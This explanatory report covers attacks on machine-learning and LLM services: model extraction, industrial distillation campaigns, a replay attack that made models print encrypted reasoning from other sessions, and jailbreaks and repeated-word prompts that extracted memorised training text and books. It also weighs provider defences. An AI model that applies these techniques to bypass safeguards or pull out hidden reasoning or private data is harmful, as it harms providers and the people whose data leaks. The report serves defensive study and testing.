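Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered and rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. The copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam, the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a second engine that adapted to each recipient. These are good reasons to doubt that the attack would have worked for long against most customers, but they don't contradict the finding that the scores made copying possible. Proofpoint recommended rejecting mail to invalid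 addresses before it could bounce, and let customers remove the score header, which it said would not affect filtering.

### Had cloud services become harder to copy?

In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and Pang (2023) tested how closely copies could match services from Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. On IMDB reviews, the copies agreed with Amazon's sentiment service 84.3 per cent of the time and with Microsoft's 86.4 per cent. On Yelp reviews, the figures were 90.9 and 92.2 per cent. Agreement varied more for copies of services that recognise facial expressions, from 64 to 84 per cent on one set of photographs.

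Public pretraining mattered even more here than in Krishna and colleagues' study. Without it, agreement with Amazon's sentiment service fell from 84.5 to 36.4 per cent for one design of copy. Elaborate query selection mattered much less. In the tests on facial expressions, picking the images judged most informative rarely beat picking them at random, and sometimes did worse. Attackers may therefore do just as well with ordinary queries, which would make it harder for providers to detect them by looking for strange ones.

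The researchers also used stored answers from 2020 to 2022 to track changes in vulnerability. Agreement with Amazon's sentiment service fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 0.2 in the second. They considered these drops too small to suggest a new defence, and suspected that most providers had added no specific protection. The study doesn't cover what those providers have done since 2023.

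### What a provider can change

Each restriction on an API makes it less useful to somebody.

| Choice | Cost to honest customers | What still works for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Return labels only | They can't set their own thresholds or send doubtful cases to a person | Searching for the boundary between labels, and training copies on labels |
| Round the scores | Less precise ranking of doubtful cases | Most attacks, with somewhat worse results |
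| Restrict logit bias | Less control over the wording and format of answers | Training copies on the text |
| Limit queries | Heavy users hit the limit | Stealing small models, or using many accounts |
| Flag unusual queries | False alarms, and closer monitoring of what they send | Sending ordinary-looking queries |
| Alter answers to mislead copies | Slightly worse answers that take more computing | Training a slightly worse copy |
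| Watermark some answers | A few deliberately wrong answers | Using the copy privately, or removing the watermark |

**Labels only.** Hiding the scores stops the equation-solving attack, but an attacker can still find the boundary between the labels. In the two-feature example, (0, 0) is negative and (1, 0) is positive. Testing the midpoint halves the gap, and doing this ten times locates the boundary at (0.5, 0), to within 0.001. A second search, between (1, 0) and (1, 2), finds it at (1, 1). The line through those points is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1 = 0, which predicts every label correctly. The attacker has used about two dozen queries, compared with three for equation-solving, and still doesn't know the confidence scores, because doubling both weights and the bias would change the scores but leave the labels the same.

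Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to make copies of larger two-class models that agreed with the originals more than 99 per cent of the time when they had only labels, about 20 times as many as when they had confidence scores. They used 108,200 queries for small neural networks, and doubted that an attack with so many queries would save an attacker any money.

Researchers have since recovered the parameters of larger networks from labels alone. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports extracting nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with four hidden layers. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. Getting past it becomes exponentially harder as networks get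 deeper, though they propose a way to reduce the problem. These methods apply to a simple kind of network, not to LLMs.

Returning only labels, without scores, barely hinders copying. It lowered the accuracy of Krishna and colleagues' copied sentiment model by 0.1 percentage points, and their translation copies were made without scores. An LLM's ordinary text is also enough for unauthorised distillation, which the next section covers.

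**Rounded scores.** Suppose the API in the worked example rounds to one decimal place and returns 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1. The attacker calculates a bias of −0.85 and weights of 1.69 and −1.35, and the copy predicts a confidence score of 0.38 at (1, 1) instead of 0.5, which is noticeably wrong but still of some use. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels. Liang and colleagues replaced exact scores with five broad bands, which lowered agreement with Amazon's facial-expression service by an average of 1.7 points and had mixed effects on Face++.

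LLM providers usually limit how many tokens they return scores for. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 as the typical maximum. This limit hides little when the model is confident. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that if an API returns true log-probabilities, the remaining uncertainty about the full distribution is no larger than the total probability of the hidden tokens. If the probabilities of the top 20 tokens add up to 0.98, the uncertainty is at most 0.02. The scores can also reveal details of the input that the query did not ask about. *What do your logits know?* (2026) predicted such details from the top 20 logits with better than chance accuracy. An application should therefore not pass these scores on to outsiders without a reason.

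**Logit controls.** When the API returned no log-probabilities, Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits using logit bias, but the attack cost about ten times more. Banning requests that use both features would have a similar effect while leaving each available separately. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens would stop their attack and still let customers block particular words. A provider can also add dummy columns to the last layer to make the model look wider than it is. This hardly changes the answers, but it hides only the width.

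**Query limits.** A limit of 1,000 queries a day would not stop someone copying Amazon's digit model, which took 650 queries. Under the same limit, Krishna and colleagues' sentiment attack would take 68 days, and collecting 4.5 million translations would take about 12 years, or 45 days with 100 accounts. Limits therefore best protect models that take many queries to copy, provided that attackers can't easily open more accounts. They also have to cover free demonstration pages, which often had no limit when Wallace and colleagues wrote.

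**Unusual queries.** Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to detect made-up queries so that the API could answer them at random. It was over 98 per cent accurate on the kind of nonsense it was trained on. However, any legitimate query it misclassified would also get a random answer, and an attacker who sends real sentences would probably evade it.

Analyzing many queries together is more promising. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, in which evidence builds up over a series of queries. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, built a monitor that estimates how much of a model one user, or several working together, could have learned so far. They tested it on decision trees hosted by BigML. Estimating this for an LLM would be much harder, since nobody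 can list all the information it contains. A legitimate customer who labels a large archive may also look very much like an attacker.

**Altered answers.** Wallace and colleagues tried choosing, from 100 alternative translations, one that was still good but would push a copy's training in the wrong direction. In their strongest setting, this lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7, but it also lowered the original model's from 34.6 to 33.8. A provider using this defense would give every customer worse translations to leave a rival's copy about one point behind its own model.

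Krishna and colleagues watermarked a model by returning wrong answers to 0.1 per cent of queries and keeping a list of them. A copy trained on the answers tends to memorise these mistakes. In one test, the copy repeated 53 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for a copy trained without the watermark. The repeated mistakes are useful evidence if a suspicious product appears on the market, but the watermark doesn't prevent the theft, and further training on other queries may remove it. The service also gives 1,000 wrong answers per million queries, which might be acceptable for a film-review site but not for a medical service.

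A provider can test these choices by attacking its own model. For each setting, it trains a copy on the API's outputs, using the same queries and budget each time, and measures how often the copy agrees with the original on ordinary customer inputs. It should also build adversarial examples on the copy and count how many also fool the original, because a change that lowers agreement by only a point or two may not stop a spammer. Before testing, the provider has to list every place where scores leave the system, including logs, error messages and email headers.

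## Detecting and limiting unauthorised distillation

Hiding an LLM's scores does not stop a customer from saving its written answers and training another model on them. Developers call this distillation. A large "teacher" model answers many prompts, and a smaller "student" model learns to write the same answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

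If *x* is a prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student to minimise

−Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer itself.

Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model's developer hasn't permitted it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that it often breaks the developer's terms of use. A company that distilled a model this way under its own name, with a paid account, would be breaking a contract. The campaigns described below allegedly also used false accounts and concealment. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses a broader definition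 that covers any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to improve another.

Providers cite safety as well as commercial reasons for objecting to unauthorised distillation. A student model can learn the teacher's abilities but run without the teacher's classifiers and monitoring, and it may not learn the teacher's refusals.

### Why copiers want the reasoning trace

Suppose a user asks a model how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 7. The answer alone, 128, gives a student model very little to learn from. A reasoning trace also includes the steps, which are to count the 142 multiples up to 999 and subtract the 14 up to 99. A student trained on many such traces can learn the method and use it on new questions.

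*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small open model trained only on the answers of GPT-5.4 mini scored 68.4 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. It scored 76.0 per cent when its training data also included approximate reasoning traces, which another model had reconstructed from the answers and short summaries of the reasoning.

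O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security tasks, and that student models given exact reasoning traces did better than those given high-level summaries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped returning full traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably began hiding Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

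### The accusations from 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, alleging that DeepSeek had jailbroken OpenAI's API to obtain hidden traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted the charge later in 2025 and that it resurfaced in 2026.

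In February 2026 OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports this and Google's complaint that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation. In April a White House memo, reported by ASIS, an association of security professionals, alleged coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

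Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the largest figures and accuses seven companies. Later that month, OpenAI described a campaign against its own models, and Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives the figures for it. In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer.

| Accuser | Accused | Period | Scale | Accounts |
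|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges | Not given separately |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 exchanges | Over 1,500 |
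| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million exchanges | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Not given |
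| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 1 to 28 July | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

Anthropic's September report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax, without counting their exchanges.

The companies used Claude for more than generating training examples. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed prompt to its requests to make Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then trained its Qwen models on the results. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected. Some companies also used Claude to grade their own models' answers or to write training software, which helps a rival without copying Claude's text.

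The US government advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

### Transfer stations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wants to use it usually buys access through a proxy service known as a "transfer station". The operator opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or uses stolen API keys. Customers send their requests to the operator, which spreads them across the accounts and several cloud platforms.

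One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. In Alibaba's case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and saw the traffic move quickly to a second pool, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

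Many resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. A developer can therefore distil a model without querying it, and no check on the provider's API will detect the purchase. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly harvested answers through their own customers. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model got answers from Claude instead, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests. The relayed material included working passwords and, in one case, surveillance footage of an individual. When access to a model is unusually cheap, the seller may be making money from the transcripts.

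### Encrypted reasoning in the wrong conversation

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. To avoid storing every customer's reasoning traces, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned each trace to the customer as an encrypted block. The customer's program sent the block back with the next request, and the provider decrypted it for the model. The customer could not read the block, and the provider could detect any change to it.

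But the customer could attach the block to a different conversation. Panfilov and colleagues found that the providers accepted blocks from other sessions, other users and often other models. Their tests suggested that each provider used one key for everything. A model that received a block out of context could be made to write out the block's contents as plain text. A weaker model from the same provider could do this, so stronger refusals in the model that produced the trace gave little protection. Fable 5's traces were an exception, because no other Claude model in the test could use them.

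The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered ones, so they checked lengths instead. On 120 programming problems, the recovered text usually had about as many tokens as the API had reported for the hidden reasoning. They estimated that recovering 10,000 long traces would cost about $720.

Developers often publish records of their agents' work, including encrypted blocks whose contents they can't see. Panfilov and colleagues examined 6,708 public sessions and found that the blocks in 4.9 per cent of them leaked at least one sensitive item. The blocks sometimes still contained passwords and API keys that the developer had removed from the visible text. An attacker could also publish a session with a prompt injection hidden in a block, which would take effect when someone else resumed the session. Anyone who publishes such records should delete the blocks first.

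The providers had some warning of this weakness. In May 2026, a researcher named Green reported that blocks could be replayed in other conversations, but said the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. OpenAI's earliest evidence of the campaign that used the weakness dates from the first week of July. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also used it against Claude.

After Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings, the attack stopped working at all three providers. OpenAI fixed the bug that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which prevents new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before a piece of reasoning. The paper does not describe Google's fix.

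### Checking accounts and finding campaigns

Account checks make false accounts more expensive to create. Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. It has also tightened checks on its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. These checks inconvenience some honest customers and may not catch an attacker who takes over a verified account.

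The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than one person could manage. This should work better against campaigns that use each account heavily. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The campaign against OpenAI sent 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four each, which no sensible usage limit would catch.

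A provider has to compare accounts to find a distillation campaign spread across many of them. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further evidence. Anthropic tries to trace the accounts to one organisation before acting, because banning them individually gives the operator time to replace them.

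Providers also need to share information about copying attempts, since a copier can switch to another provider's models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity abilities because of its safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

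### Protecting the reasoning itself

**Summarised reasoning** gives customers a short account of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Having a model write the summary takes some extra computing, and the summary leaves out details that a developer might need to find a mistake.

**Binding reasoning to its conversation** stops the replay attack. The provider already attaches a code, called an authentication tag, that shows whether anyone has altered the encrypted block. Panfilov and colleagues propose including the conversation in the calculation:

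tag = MAC(*k*, block, account, hash of the conversation so far)

Here *k* is the provider's secret key, a hash is a short fingerprint of the text, and MAC is a function that only someone with the key can compute. If a customer moves the block to another account or changes an earlier message, the tag no longer matches and the API rejects the block. The provider can instead store the traces itself and give customers only a reference number, but this requires more storage and a more complicated API.

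Binding breaks some legitimate programs. Developers edit earlier messages to correct errors, shorten long histories or try two continuations of the same task. They may also switch to a cheaper model partway through. OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that follows an edited message, so the model continues without it. Anthropic's restriction applies only to new accounts. This presumably spares existing customers from rewriting their software, but it may make older accounts more valuable to resellers.

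A provider can test its binding by replaying blocks from its own test accounts in another session, under another account, with another model and after an edit. Each replay should fail. Even perfect binding would not have stopped the method Alibaba allegedly used, which was to get Claude to write out its reasoning within the original conversation.

**Classifiers** look for requests of that kind and for reasoning in the model's output. OpenAI's output classifiers also check the text a model sends to outside tools, since someone copying the model could ask it to put its reasoning there. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent for Anthropic's classifiers. If this is a share of legitimate requests, a developer who sends a million could have up to 1,000 blocked. Anthropic may charge for blocked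 requests.

### What the reported reductions measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that this figure measures the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

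This figure covers real attackers, so it is more informative than a laboratory test. But Anthropic can only count extraction it recognises, and *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a drop in suspected extraction. If some copiers switched to a method Anthropic cannot yet detect, the figure would overstate the improvement. It also leaves out transcripts that resellers collect from ordinary users.

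OpenAI's figure comes from an internal test in which attackers tried to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. Attacks succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison was controlled, but it covered only attacks that OpenAI had thought to include.

Both percentages are averages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An average of 0.2 per cent could mean that every technique works once in 500 attempts, or that one technique in 500 works every time. The second would be much worse, because a copier can search for that technique and then use it on a large scale. Anthropic describes an attacker who tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign from the few that succeeded. OpenAI could make its result more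 useful by also publishing the success rate of the best attack.

Even a 99 per cent reduction can leave a copier with plenty of data. One per cent of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, while the experiment that raised a small model's mathematics score by 7.6 percentage points used 10,000 prompts.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Javaheri and colleagues argue that researchers have been testing defences against distillation too early. Researchers usually train a student model on the protected outputs and measure its performance immediately. A serious rival would then train the student further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and training makes the correct ones more likely.

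Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct answer if the model sometimes finds one. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the student's chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is 0.01 per cent, 100 attempts give a 1 per cent chance of at least one success. If flawed traces raise *p* to 2 per cent, that chance rises to 87 per cent. The student still fails 98 per cent of the time, so a test straight after distillation would make the defence look excellent, even though the student now produces correct answers that reinforcement learning can use.

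The researchers first tested antidistillation sampling, which alters a teacher's outputs to make them worse training material. They used three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. All three looked effective immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered outputs. The strongest version still worked, but mainly because it made the teacher perform so badly.

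This weakens the US agencies' advice to alter responses subtly for suspected distillers. A provider could make larger changes for suspects only, but honest customers wrongly suspected would get bad answers without knowing why. The agencies also say that distillers check the quality of the responses they receive, so they might notice large changes.

Javaheri and colleagues then gave summaries of the reasoning traces, along with the final answers, to a weak model, which filled in the missing steps. They trained a student on the result. After reinforcement learning, the student had improved about as much as one trained on the full traces. The invented steps only had to be similarly useful to the hidden ones and did not have to match them. The researchers applied the same method to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and concluded that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaves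 enough information to reconstruct an approximate trace.

In OpenAI's comparison, exact traces still had an advantage after some reinforcement learning, which appears to conflict with the result above. Both results could be right, because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and tested coding and security, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded their summaries before training and tested mathematics. Their student models that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a large company's models, although they offer a theoretical argument that it should.

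Until someone tests larger models, a provider shouldn't assume that cutting trace theft by 99 per cent cuts a rival's gains by nearly as much. It can test its own defence by giving three student models the same amount of reinforcement learning. The first is also trained on everything the API returns, the second is also trained on full traces, and the third gets only reinforcement learning. The defence has worked only if the first student performs about as well as the third.

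Removing steps from the answers themselves would hinder copiers more, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs those steps. Javaheri and colleagues therefore see more promise in defences that analyse many requests together, such as campaign detection.

### Doubts about who did it and how much it helped

The accused companies' replies to the 2026 allegations are hard to find. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no response. DeepSeek's 2025 rebuttal came before the more detailed accusations and doesn't address them.

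Anthropic says that it matched internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, in some cases to named staff or a company's product schedule, and that other companies saw the same activity. It has not released the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking Moonshot to the July campaign and told Johnson it was withholding details for security reasons. Shared resellers also make attribution harder, because traffic from one network may come from several companies.

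Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year, so the list may refer to those updates, but in that case the advisory's dates are wrong. The advisory also includes gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI released that model for anyone to download and adapt.

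Panfilov and colleagues offer some independent evidence about Moonshot. When they started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short fragment of Claude's, its later reasoning and answers became more like Claude's, sometimes almost word for word. One would expect this if Kimi K3 had trained on Claude's traces. But the analysis was exploratory and cannot show how Moonshot obtained any such text.

The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Anthropic says that the companies' apparently rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. This claim needs independent evidence because Anthropic competes with these companies and its account supports the export controls on advanced chips that it campaigns for.

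Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that distillation plays a smaller role. In almost all their tests, reinforcement learning alone improved a model more than distillation alone, and the two together worked best. A copier would still need computing power, expertise and problems to train on for reinforcement learning, which takes more computing power than any other part of training after a model has learned to predict text. Distillation probably gives these companies a valuable head start, but no published experiment shows how large it is for a leading model.

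### What customers lose when reasoning is hidden

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents. The reasoning trace often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and a summary may omit it. Someone who can't see the full trace may not notice the problem until the agent has done damage.

O'Shei concedes that the full trace is not always reliable either, and some of the GPT-5 reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues recovered was close to unreadable. Still, a customer could search a confusing trace for a file name or a web address, which isn't possible if the provider hides the text.

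A provider could show full traces to customers whose identity it has verified, much as Anthropic offers Mythos to approved organisations. This would help the companies that run the riskiest agents, but it carries the same added risk of account theft. Customers without this access can log every tool call and its result. The provider can't hide these because the customer's own program carries out the calls. The log shows what an agent did but often not why, and it may come too late to stop an action that takes effect immediately.

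## Testing for leaks of training text and private conversations

A language-model service can expose other people's text as well as the provider's model. The model may output passages it memorised in training. An outsider may be able to tell whether a certain text was in the training data, even if the model never repeats it. An eavesdropper or another customer may also find out what someone is currently discussing with the model. These three leaks need separate tests, because an eavesdropper can intercept the answers of a model that has memorised nothing. Earlier sections covered private text that escapes through injected instructions or replayed reasoning traces.

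### Why models memorise some passages

Training makes each token in the training text a little more probable after the tokens before it. A licence notice copied onto thousands of websites pushes the model's parameters in the same direction repeatedly, while a passage that appears once adjusts them only once. Small gains in probability matter because the model has to get every token right to reproduce a passage. If each correct token has a probability of 0.9, the chance of 50 correct tokens in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. At 0.99 the chance is about 61 per cent, and at 0.999 it is about 95 per cent.

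Larger models memorise more, probably because they have enough parameters to fit individual passages as well as general patterns. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, had several models write a billion tokens each. They counted output as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that appeared verbatim in a nine-terabyte collection of internet text. For Meta's LLaMA, 0.29 per cent of the output was memorised at 7 billion parameters and 0.79 per cent at 65 billion.

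An earlier study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 with short pieces of internet text and checked the output by hand using Google searches. It confirmed about 600 memorised passages, or roughly 0.00001 per cent of the training data. With automated checking, Nasr and colleagues found about 166,000 different memorised 50-token sequences in GPT-2's output. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one long passage can contain many such sequences, but the first study clearly missed most of what its method could recover.

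### Text recovered from commercial models

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, at first seemed much safer because only 0.02 per cent of its output under ordinary prompts was memorised. But when Nasr and colleagues made it repeat a single word many times, it sometimes stopped behaving like a chatbot and produced ordinary internet text, some of it copied from its training data. Memorised text then appeared about 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered over 10,000 different memorised passages. The longest had more than 4,000 characters, and some contained personal details that identified dozens of people in total.

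The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack didn't work on the other commercial models they tried, but it showed that ChatGPT's chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. A tester therefore can't conclude much from a model that repeats no training text under normal use.

Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books in *Extracting books from production language models*. Between August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for the next part. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to use a jailbreak, sending the request again and again with random changes to its spelling until one version worked. The table shows the results for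 the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Versions tried before one worked | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

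The scoring counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue it, so the text recovered in the other tests was memorized rather than skilfully guessed.

These are selected results, however. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, used different settings for each model, and recovered 10 per cent or less in most of their experiments. The table isn't a ranking of the models, and all four developers have since released newer ones. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than it wrote.

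A developer has the training data, so it can test more directly by prompting the model with the start of a real training passage and checking whether the model completes it. Nasr and colleagues compared this test with an outsider's attack on GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The direct test found 5,010 memorised sequences in their sample. The attack had found only 1,799 of these, but it also found 618 that the direct test missed, so a developer should use both.

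### Reducing memorisation

**Removing duplicates** before training should help, because repeated text is easier to extract. It takes one large processing job and saves the computing power that training on repeats would use. However, it can help less than expected. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of Pythia, an open model trained both with and without duplicates. At 6.9 billion parameters, 0.55 per cent of the ordinary version's output was memorised, and 0.60 per cent of the output from the version without duplicates. Removing repeated documents may leave behind paragraphs that many different documents quote.

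**Differential privacy** limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. If *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ by one record, *M* is the training procedure and *S* is any set of possible models, then

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including a record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which promises very little. Developers get the guarantee by capping how far each record can move the parameters and adding random noise.

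The noise makes training more expensive and the model less accurate, especially on rare facts, because it obscures them much as it obscures secrets. The guarantee is also much weaker for text that appears in many records, so developers should still remove duplicates first. They have to choose this method before training, because it can't protect an existing model.

An output filter, which can be added later, compares each answer with an index of protected text and blocks long matches. The index can be large. Nasr and colleagues needed 45 terabytes to search their nine terabytes of text quickly. A filter will also block some legitimate quotations, such as standard contract clauses, unless the provider makes exceptions.

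Google's API had such a filter and sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about copyrighted material. Ahmed and colleagues found settings that mostly avoided this. With Claude, they avoided refusals by requesting shorter pieces of text. A filter that adds up matches across a conversation should be harder to evade than one that checks each answer separately.

### Was this text in the training data?

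A membership inference test checks whether a given text was in a model's training data. The result can be sensitive even if the text is already known. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, proof that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

*Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that most tests rely on models assigning higher probabilities to text they were trained on. A simple test calculates the text's perplexity, the measure used earlier to detect odd inputs, and classifies the text as training data if its perplexity is below a chosen threshold. But a common phrase has low perplexity whether or not the model was trained on the document that contains it.

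Many published successes on LLMs are unreliable because of how researchers chose the texts to compare. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so researchers typically assumed that older texts were in it (members) and that texts published after the model's release were not (non-members). Suppose the members are encyclopedia articles from 2021 and the non-members are articles from 2024. A program that looks for the words "in 2023" can separate many of them without using the model.

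*SoK* (2024) checked six datasets from this research, ranging from books to academic papers, with a classifier given only the list of words in each text. The paper found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. A test that appears to work on such data may be detecting a text's age or subject instead of its presence in the training data.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a text was in an LLM's training data. Developers train on enormous datasets, often in a single pass, so any one text may leave little trace. Texts inside and outside the training set also share many phrases, which makes them harder to tell apart. The first reason applies less to a company that trains a model with several passes over a small set of customer records, because each record then has far more influence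 on the model.

A company that trains its own model can randomly split a set of similar records in half, train on only one half, and check whether the membership test can tell the halves apart. It should also try to separate them with a classifier that never sees the model. If that classifier beats chance, the split was faulty. Differential privacy is the most direct defence, because it limits how much including a record can change the model. Output filters that block copied passages don't help, since the test needs only probabilities.

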